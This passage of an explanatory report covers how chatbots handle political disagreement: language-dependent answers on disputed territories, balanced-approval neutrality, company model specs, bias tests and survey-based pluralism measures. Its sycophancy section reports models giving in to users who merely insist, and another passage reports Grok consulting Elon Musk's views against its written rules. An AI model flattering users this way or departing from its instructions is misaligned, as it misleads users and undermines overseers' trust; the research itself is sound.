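The peacekeeper instruction made GPT-4's answers more consistent across languages in one of the paper's three case studies and less consistent in the other two. On Crimea, GPT-4 had answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, and as a peacekeeper it answered "Ukraine" in both. On the Golan Heights, which Israel annexed and most states regard as Syrian, it had answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it answered "Israel" in Hebrew and "Syria" in Arabic. Its answers on Taiwan also agreed before the instruction and differed after it. A prompt that reduces average bias can therefore create new inconsistencies in particular disputes.

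BorderLines has two limits as a test of good answers. Its instructions required GPT-4 always to pick one country, so the model could not give a reply like the one about Crimea above, although it often added a note about the rival claim. The scoring also compared each answer with the country that controls the territory, so naming Syria for the Golan Heights counted as a mismatch even though most states would agree with that answer.

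Models newer than GPT-4 show the same tendency on other questions. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* scored models on US–China disputes, with positive scores for answers that lean towards the American position and negative scores for those closer to China's. In results that cover models from 2026, all eleven leaned further towards China on its South China Sea claims when the questions were in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored 1.27 in English and 0.05 in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, changed least, from −1.73 to −1.91, so a developer that tested only for consistency between languages would have ranked it best, even though it was the most one-sided overall.

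*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem, with 15 of 17 models taking inconsistent stances on Taiwan's sovereignty between Chinese and English.

The broadest test is about the war in Ukraine. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so −100 would be entirely pro-Ukrainian. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with scores of −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers also tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size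 of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors).

The Sango result may come from poor understanding of the language rather than from politics. A model that understands a language poorly may give middling scores to everything, which would pull the balance towards zero. Poor understanding could not easily explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since both have plenty of text online.

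Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the multilingual text on which companies train models, but does not trace any statement to its source. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining, and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. The experiment used 79 invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, with two opposite questions about each. It excluded cases where the model's answer did not flip with the question, because those could reflect the wording more than a preference for one country. If post-training is the source, a developer could reduce the bias a lot by changing its raters and tuning data, without having to clean all the pretraining data.

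Telling a model to be unbiased is unlikely to remove its bias. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts of them. The models favoured particular national accounts, and simple debiasing prompts had only a limited effect. Swapping the labels on the accounts changed some judgments, which suggests that the models judged an account partly by the country it was attributed to.

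### Approval from both sides

Consistency is not enough for evaluative questions, because a chatbot could praise the founder equally warmly in every language. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no answer can be perfectly neutral but that developers can approximate neutrality. It relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", though developers still need a way to measure that degree.

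Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose asking people on both sides of a dispute how much they approve of each possible answer. They first discard any answer for which there is an alternative that one side approves of more and the other side approves of at least as much. Of the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they call neutral the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

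To test the idea, they chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and took ten questions on each from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Each question received eight answers. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote the other three, one for each side and a "balanced" one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 American participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

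| Answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

These averages show why the definition has two steps. The gap in approval between the two sides was as small for Grok's answers as for the balanced ones, so equal approval alone would have rated them the same, even though both sides liked the balanced ones more. When the researchers applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer won on 60% of issues, and no other answer won on more than 15%.

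People approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that agreed with them, by about 0.06 on average for each side. The difference was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. People who think an issue has only one legitimate side see balance itself as a fault. One participant who disliked a balanced answer wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

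The method is promising for the question of whether the founder was a great man. A developer could recruit his admirers and critics, instead of American liberals and conservatives, and look for an answer that both groups accept. Stray and colleagues designed the definition to work without a left–right scale, but they have tried it only in the United States.

They also rightly restricted it to disputes about values. If half the raters deny the massacre, a truthful answer will get low approval from them, and the most evenly approved answer may be vague. The researchers suspect that opposing readers would punish each other's falsehoods and so keep answers factual. That might work when a falsehood favours one side, but it would fail when a falsehood suits both, for example if two neighbouring nations would each prefer to forget a massacre that their armies committed together against a third people.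 A developer should therefore check the facts first and use approval to choose among accurate answers.

### Giving way to the user

A chatbot may start with a fair answer and abandon it when the user complains. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that pluralism requires both showing the range of reasonable views, which researchers call Overton pluralism, and keeping disagreement visible within a conversation. They use "repair" to mean a change of position in response to reasons rather than insistence.

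In one example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency, and the chatbot explains the risk. The user replies that the chatbot is being too cautious and should just confirm the plan. The chatbot then says that going ahead makes sense, even though only the user's mood has changed.

The researchers wrote 198 two-message scripts of this kind on health, money, civic life, relationships, work and disputed facts. In the second message, the user always insisted or complained without giving new evidence. The researchers ran all the scripts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them on GPT-4o, both of which now have successors. Three independent people coded the replies.

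| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second reply moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that responded to reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average repair score, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The repair score multiplies three judgments about the second reply: whether it states that its perspective is partial, whether it mentions the conflict with other views or evidence, and whether it either keeps the original position with a justification or changes it for good reasons. A zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero.

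The reported rates of giving in are probably too high. When coders could not tell why a model had changed its position, they had to record it as giving in. Counting these doubtful cases raises the reported rate, though the paper says it makes the rate a lower bound. In a third of the scripts, the user defended a broadly correct claim, so some of the movement towards the user was also movement towards the truth. The study also had no comparison in which the user followed up politely, which would have shown how much of the movement came from pressure.

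Even allowing generously for these problems, the models shifted towards the user's view too often for a company to assume that their first answers would hold. They did best on disputed facts, where they sometimes kept to the evidence, and worst on relationships and work. Questions about the founder's greatness are probably more like questions about relationships and work. If so, an admirer who complained twice might end up with praise and a critic who did the same with condemnation, although both first received the same balanced paragraph.

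The repair score is less suitable for settled facts. Suppose a user insists that the massacre never happened, and the chatbot replies that the signed order and the graves prove it did. The reply would score zero unless the chatbot also called its own perspective partial, which would be false modesty.

### What companies tell their models

The companies' published rules recommend most of the same things but differ over who can override them. OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Its rules have different levels of authority. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" in the 2025 version as a user-level rule, which means that users can override it. The rule to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion is also user-level.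 A user can therefore get a neutral account of the founder by default, or a speech for or against him on request. Under a separate guideline, no topic is off limits unless the Spec's stricter prohibitions apply.

TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* questions whether a model can supply "important context" without entering the controversy. This is difficult because a chatbot summarizing a founder's life in four sentences must either mention a massacre or leave it out, and whichever it does, one side will resent it. Instructing the chatbot to be objective doesn't determine which facts it should include.

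Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics, and people across the political spectrum should be right to regard it as fair. Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". That condition roughly matches the distinction between empirical and evaluative disputes. The constitution doesn't specify whose consensus counts, which matters if historians in the founder's country disagree with historians elsewhere.

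Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn off its balanced treatment of disputed questions. A debate practice app, for example, could have Claude argue only that a nation's founder was a great man. But operators cannot have Claude give users false information that could deceive them, so a history app could not have it sincerely deny a massacre that the evidence establishes. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral. Where neutrality isn't possible, it aims for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can be reasonably comfortable with.

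xAI's instructions are shorter and more combative. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the prompt for Grok 4, tells the model to search for sources that represent all parties when a question is controversial, and to assume that subjective views from the media and from X users are biased. Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if empirical evidence supports them well. If a user demands a partisan answer or a certain format for a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the demand. This differs sharply from OpenAI's rule, under which a user may ask for one side only.

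The instruction about evidence is sound for empirical disputes, but singling out "politically incorrect" claims suggests which way the answers should lean. According to The Decoder, a New York Times test found that by 11 July 2025 changes to the prompt had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, although it still leaned left on topics such as abortion. A developer that wanted only accuracy could ask for well-supported claims without mentioning whether they are politically incorrect.

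Grok's behaviour also departed from its written rules. Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's views when asked about American immigration policy, but not when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder notes that nothing in its prompt told it to consult Musk's views. xAI then added a line, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Only tests of the model can reveal such a gap, though published instructions make it easier for outsiders to spot.

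### How companies test for political bias

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes OpenAI's test of whether ChatGPT talks as if it had political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers a contested topic from only one side. According to the article, OpenAI never defines "bias". The test is still useful against flattery, because a model that answered an angry message about the founder with more anger would do badly. But a calm, impersonal answer could pass all three checks and still get the history wrong.

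Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for the same kind of help, but from opposite political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the replies on whether they are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. For equal helpfulness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than the other models did, in 46% of its replies.

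The pairs can expose a double standard that nobody would notice in a single answer, such as three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. However, the grader looks for equally strong evidence on both sides. That is reasonable for tax policy, but if the two requests were for the case that the massacre happened and the case that it didn't, an honest model would give better evidence for the first and could lose marks for it.

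Stray and colleagues criticise company tests for being proprietary, ignoring human judgments and reducing politics to an American left and right. The first criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which published its dataset and grading instructions, but the others mostly hold. Anthropic compared its AI graders with each other and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But two models can agree because they miss the same problems, and their agreement doesn't show whether voters feel misrepresented.

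Anthropic acknowledges that the test concentrates on American politics and examines only one reply at a time. It would miss a model that changes its answer about Crimea when the user switches to Russian, or one that gives a balanced account of the founder and drops it after the first complaint. A developer with users in many countries could add both checks with little extra work, by repeating each pair in the languages of the people who disagree and by objecting to each answer without giving a reason.

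## Choosing and testing a form of pluralism

A balanced answer about the founder suits a citizen who is making up her mind. It is less useful to a speechwriter who needs the best case for one side, or to a pollster who wants to predict survey results. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can handle disagreement, all of which they count as pluralism. A developer has to choose among them before testing, because a model can do well at one and badly at another.

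### The three forms

In these definitions, x is a question and y is a possible answer.

- Overton pluralism: the Overton window, W(x), is the set of all reasonable answers to x. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to x includes every answer in W(x), either as a list or in a synthesis.
- Steerable pluralism: A is a set of viewpoints that the model should be able to adopt, such as a religion, a philosophy or a political outlook. A model is steerably pluralistic if, for every viewpoint a in A, its response to x under a is faithful to a.
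- Distributional pluralism: G is a group of people. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for every y, the probability that the model answers y equals the share of G who answer y.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a term from political science for the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.

Suppose x is "Should comedians be free to mock the founder?" and a survey in the founder's country finds that 50% of people say yes, 30% say no and 20% are unsure.

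| Form | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Gives one reply with all three positions: he was a politician and should be open to ridicule; mocking him insults the nation he built; or it depends on whether the joke is about his policies or his people |
| Steerable | Argues only that he deserves protection when a user asks for a traditionalist's view, and only that satire should be free when a user asks for a civil libertarian's |
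| Distributional | Over 100 separate conversations, answers "yes" in about 50, "no" in about 30 and "I'm not sure" in about 20 |

Wu and Bodhwani point out that a developer must also say whose answers count. The percentages would probably differ between the founder's country, its emigrants and its neighbour, and the neighbours may find some answers reasonable that hardly anyone in the founder's country would accept. Researchers have barely studied this for Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and all four treated their participants as a single population.

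### When each form suits, and how it fails

An Overton answer works well for advice and evaluative questions, where a chatbot that picked one reasonable answer could sway users for no good reason. But a user who wanted a yes or no gets several paragraphs, and if every view comes with its own qualifications, she may finish reading without knowing which considerations matter most.

People will also argue about which views belong in the window. A narrow window leaves out people who have a real case, and a broad one creates false balance.

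A speechwriter, a novelist or a debating society needs a model that can take a side on request. But if the developer defines a viewpoint too broadly, the model may stereotype the people who hold it. When a user asks for the opinion of "a villager", the chatbot may invent someone who reveres the founder without reservation, although real villagers include relatives of the people he is accused of killing. The developer also has to decide which viewpoints to exclude, such as hatred of an ethnic group.

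Steering can also create echo chambers if the chatbot adopts each user's outlook by default. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) warns that fitting a model to a group's opinions can change its other behaviour, and that the usual score for how well it matches the group doesn't measure those changes.

Distributional pluralism suits research on populations, such as testing a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. It is a poor way to answer one person, because chance would decide whether she got a yes or a no, and her neighbour might get the opposite answer. It also reproduces prejudice in proportion to its popularity. If 30% of the country thinks that a minority should not vote, a perfectly matched model will say so in 30% of its answers to that question. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first restricting the model to reasonable answers, which brings back the argument about which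 answers fall inside the window.

Users can often learn about a population without this lottery, because the chatbot can report that about half the country would allow the jokes. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the spread of a model's own answers with the spread it gives when asked for percentages, and finds that the second is closer in shape to human opinion.

For a general chatbot, an Overton answer is therefore the best default on evaluative questions, with one side's case available on request. Ordinary training may already push models toward such answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examined the loss of variety that researchers had seen after alignment training and attributed most of it to two changes. Models stopped giving irrelevant or unhelpful answers, and they wrote longer answers that combined points the untuned model would have made in separate replies.

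### Measuring the distance from a population

To test distributional pluralism, a researcher needs the model's percentages for each answer as well as the population's. The researcher can ask the same question many times in fresh conversations, read off the probability that the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to state the percentages. The first method needs many repetitions to give a precise estimate. With 100 repetitions, a true share of 50% will usually come out between 40% and 60%.

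Suppose the model answers the question about comedians with 95% yes, 3% no and 2% unsure. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

**½ × (|0.50 − 0.95| + |0.30 − 0.03| + |0.20 − 0.02|) = ½ × 0.90 = 0.45**

A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means the model and the population have no answer in common. To match the population here, 45% of the model's answers would have to change from yes to something else.

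Total variation ignores how far apart the answers are. When they have a natural order, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each share of answers by the number of steps it has to move and adds the results. If "unsure" lies between yes and no, 18% of the model's answers have to move one step and 27% have to move two, for a distance of 0.72. A second model that answered 5% yes, 30% no and 65% unsure would have the same total variation distance as the first, 0.45, but its Wasserstein distance would be only 0.45, because all its errors are a single step.

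A model's answers can be a small distance from those of a whole population and still misrepresent the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a population consists of two equal groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%, so its distance from the whole population is 0, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

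A model can also score well by being vague. *Speak vs. Know* ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. Mongolia came second, but only because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so its rank doesn't show any special knowledge of Mongolia.

Most comparisons also examine each survey question separately. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) criticises earlier work for ignoring correlations between answers to different questions. For example, people who oppose jokes about the founder may also want his portrait to stay in classrooms. A model could match the percentage of people who hold each view while simulating a country in which those who hold one usually reject the other.

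### Counting the views an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition of Overton pluralism into a score:

**coverage = number of views the response represents ÷ number of views in the window**

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so the maximum is 1.

To find the window, the researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Each participant wrote short answers to three of the questions and voted on at least ten answers by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who tended to agree with the same answers, and each group counted as one view. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well responses from eight models represented their own perspective. A response covered a view if the people who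 held that view rated the response at least 4 on average.

On gun control, the procedure found six views. A response that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six and score 0.33. A second version of the score weights views by popularity and gives the same response about 0.66. The unweighted version gives small minorities more protection, but it depends more on how finely the algorithm divides people.

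The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score and 0.48 on the weighted one. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would have earned a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. Even when the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the unweighted score reached only 0.69.

These figures may understate how many views the responses contained. A rating of 4 means "mostly represented", and someone whose view is fairly summarised in one paragraph out of six could reasonably choose 3. If everyone did that, a response that included every view would score zero.

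Coverage is also different from neutrality. On 15 political questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage, although an earlier study ranked it the second most politically slanted model. A bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves most views out. Across seven models, those with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, but with so few models, the correlation (−0.41) could easily be chance.

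Human studies are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting scores and the human ones, but they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. Comparing the eight predicted scores directly with the eight human scores gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place in the human ranking to first in the predicted one. A developer could use predicted ratings for quick checks during development, but should not use them to rank finished models.

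Mundada, Surana and colleagues test free-form answers another way in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They break a crowd's replies to a question into separate claims, then check how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when users revealed their beliefs. A developer should therefore ask about the founder both neutrally and as an admirer, since the model may list fewer of the founder's faults to an admirer.

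### Speaking for a community

A test of steerable pluralism has to check whether the model represents a viewpoint correctly, because a model that changes its answer when the user names a group may only be repeating stereotypes.

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, used 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each community from its popular posts and comments. The benchmark has 12,149 items and sets a model four tasks:

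- choose which of about four comments a community would like best;
- predict how the community's approval divides among the comments;
- write a reply in the community's manner, which AI judges compare with other models' replies;
- work out which community produced a given pattern of approval.

The best of 17 models on the first task, DeepSeek-V3, chose correctly 40% of the time and GPT-4o 39%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models did much better on the fourth task, in which GPT-4o identified the right community 84% of the time, though guessing may also succeed more often on that task. They did worse with small communities than with popular ones. A chatbot that can imitate the founder's many admirers may therefore speak poorly for a small group of exiles.

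The second task shows again why a single distance measure is not enough to judge a model. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the real division of approval, but it identified the most popular comment less than 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. That could happen if it often gave several comments equal shares, which would keep the distance small without requiring any knowledge of the community.

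Reddit votes are an imperfect record of values, because people also vote for comments that are funny or were posted early. For a subject like the founder, a developer would do better to ask people who hold a view whether the chatbot has stated it fairly.

If the chatbot fails such a test, it may have lost the ability to identify which response matches the requested viewpoint. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) examined why models become harder to steer after training and found that this was a more common cause than refusals, which accounted for only a small share of the loss. The developer therefore shouldn't assume that a safety rule is blocking the answer.

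### Models compared with national surveys

In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, and compared models' answers with those of people in many countries. As Ziaei summarises in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), the models' answers were more similar to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries than to opinions elsewhere. Durmus and colleagues also found that asking a model to answer for a particular country could lead it to give stereotyped answers.

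In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Each model's position depended on its answers to ten survey questions, on topics including trust, national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the models to answer as someone from a given country, the match with that country's position improved for some countries and stayed poor or got worse for others.

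Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the method with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in its self-expressive half.

These studies mostly measure a model's average answer. Newer work also measures the spread of answers and finds that models portray populations as too uniform. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' portraits of different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, whereas real survey results differed much more between countries.

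Ziaei measured the same tendency within countries by giving models short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries, including details such as age, religion and general outlook, and asking how each person had answered. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones, so a score of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers. GPT-4o scored 0.58 and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.60. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, scored 1.22 before instruction training and 0.59 after the first stage of a common training recipe, which supports Sorensen and colleagues' suspicion that standard training reduces distributional pluralism.

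The most accurate model in the study, which Ziaei had trained on other survey questions, predicted 57.9% of individual answers correctly. It kept 70% to 87% of the real spread of answers for Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% for Nigeria. Predicting each country's most common answer for everyone in that country would have been right 63.2% of the time. That method would beat every model on accuracy while erasing all disagreement within each country, so accuracy is a bad test of whether a model represents a nation.

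*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (November 2026) found similar errors in models' predictions of American opinion about vaccines. In the survey, 43% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. Gemini 3 Flash predicted that answer for 28% of respondents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 14% and GPT-5.4-mini for 5%. On another question about vaccine safety, a quarter of respondents chose the neutral option, but the models almost never predicted it. An ordinary statistical predictor that used the same six facts about each person also produced too little variety. Part of the problem therefore applies to any method that predicts each person's most likely answer, because such predictions underrepresent less likely answers.

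The wording of the task affects these comparisons too. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models and measured how far the models' answers were from those of people in the matching country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the distance for prompts that mentioned the user's country, prompts that asked the model to answer as a person from that country, and prompts that asked it to predict such a person's answer.

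| Model | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three prompts made almost no difference. GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers was 0.343 with no country in the prompt, and its best prompt reduced that by only about a fifth. But no model could get a perfect score, because the researchers compared one answer from the model with the whole spread of human answers. The prompts helped most on religion, gender roles and work, and least on trust in institutions and democracy. A developer who wants to know what the founder's country thinks should therefore ask the model for a prediction instead of an impersonation, and should trust it less on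 political institutions.

Training a model directly on survey results can bring its answers closer to the public's. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026), Jo trained a small Llama model on the percentages from American opinion polls. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Making all the model's answers more random by one fixed amount was enough to lower the distance to 0.17, so about half of the improvement could have come from correcting overconfidence.

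The training carried over better between closely related subjects, such as politics and trust in institutions. Jo trained a second copy on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and it lost its ability to write creatively. So a model that learns to match a country's opinions on taxes may still be wrong about its opinions on satire, and may get worse at writing satire.

More basically, survey answers may not predict what people want in a real situation. For Re³Culture, Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed standard questionnaires about their values, then said which values should take priority in concrete situations, such as family disputes, and how they would respond. Their questionnaire results only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. A citizen who ranks respect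 for tradition highly in a questionnaire may still put honesty first when a grandchild asks about the massacre.

Models that role-played the four cultures did better with a cultural prompt than without one, but they still produced less variety than the real participants and gave too much weight to particular subgroups. Participants answered only questions they had rated as important and distinctive in their culture. The data is therefore useful for tests on sensitive topics, but not for estimating how often these cultures would disagree about a chatbot's everyday replies.

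### When the questionnaire makes the result

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether surveys measure anything stable in a model. They tested three assumptions on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet: that a model's cultural leanings stay the same when only the format of a question changes, that its leanings on a few issues predict its leanings on others, and that a prompt can reliably give it the outlook of a chosen culture.

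To test the first assumption, they took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, so that a list began with "not at all important" instead of "very important", and asked for either the number of an option or its text. Neither change alters a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between 15 countries was 0.114, and the changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A ranking of the countries a model resembles could therefore depend on the format of the questions.

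The researchers then had the models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite values. When the models had to give reasons before rating the letters, their average preference between long-term and short-term thinking moved by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. By contrast, none of four changes to the task moved their preferences about hierarchy by more than about 0.11, so instability on one value does not imply instability on all.

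Adding a neutral option to a forced-choice test can change the result completely. Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues later got a similar kind of ranking from a four-point scale with no middle option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair among 11 countries. The forced answers may still be worth knowing for anyone who plans to give the model a task that requires such choices, but they are weak evidence of a settled belief about whose lives matter.

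The second assumption also failed, but the failure wasn't specific to AI. With data from either real respondents or models, when the researchers grouped countries by only one or two cultural values, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance. This is a reason to use longer questionnaires.

The researchers found that when models were steered to answer on behalf of a country, their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Better prompts, optimised on half of the questions, cut the ratio to 1.9. By this measure, a developer with no data on the founder's country would do better to use a survey from almost any other country than to ask a model. Some of the distance may be because national averages lie near the middle of a scale while a model picks a single option.

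Later studies differ on how much the order of options matters. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on texts with different mixtures of opinion and measured how their agreement with those opinions changed. Reversing the options usually reversed the direction of the change, so the same training could appear to work or backfire depending on the order. But in *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, reversing the options moved the average score by only 0.03. Averaging over many models could hide larger shifts in opposite directions, but the result suggests that some questionnaires are less sensitive to option order than others.

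Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise for each model and question. They added the variation from repeating the question to the variation from rewording the prompt, then divided the sum by the differences between models. The result was above 1, meaning the noise exceeded the differences, in 49 of 117 cases, including six of GPT-4o's ten. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries.

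The general lean towards self-expression still held up, since every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place showed it under neutral instructions. Their noise measure doesn't undermine this finding, because it tests whether models can be told apart, and models that all lean the same way will be hard to tell apart. Claims that one model is closer to Sweden and another to Canada are much less secure.

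Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run such surveys publish their methods before they see any results, and then try to overturn what they find. A developer that wants to compare its chatbot with opinion in the founder's country and in the neighbouring one could choose the questions in advance, ask them in both orders, with and without a neutral option and in several tones, and report the full range of distances between the chatbot's answers and each country's. If the ranges for the two countries overlap, the developer has no grounds for telling either government that the chatbot shares its people's views.

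## Training one model on conflicting preferences

After surveying people and choosing a form of pluralism, a developer still has to change how the model behaves. RLHF normally does this by giving each possible reply a single score. When raters disagree about the founder sketch, the developer's method of computing that score determines whose preferences the model follows, often without anyone having chosen that outcome.

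### From choices to one score

A rater sees two replies to the same request and marks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each reply a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

**P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))**

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split, and if A's score is 0.41 higher, it predicts that 60% of raters will choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then learns to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

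The formula treats disagreement as noise, so a 60–40 split gives A the same lead whether all the raters were nearly indifferent or 60% loved the sketch and 40% were outraged. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context": anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its mostly well-off users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. Most say no, so the chatbot mentions the grants less. This saves most users a little reading, but poorer students may lose their chance of affording college.

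One score can also hide a conflict between values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high mark on one quality can mask a serious failure on another. A very funny sketch could outscore a milder one even though it calls the founder's people sheep.

### How the reward model ranks three replies

Suppose the chatbot can answer the request for a sketch with blunt satire (A), gentle satire (B) or a refusal (C). Sixty percent of the raters rank the replies A, B, C, and the other forty percent rank them B, C, A.

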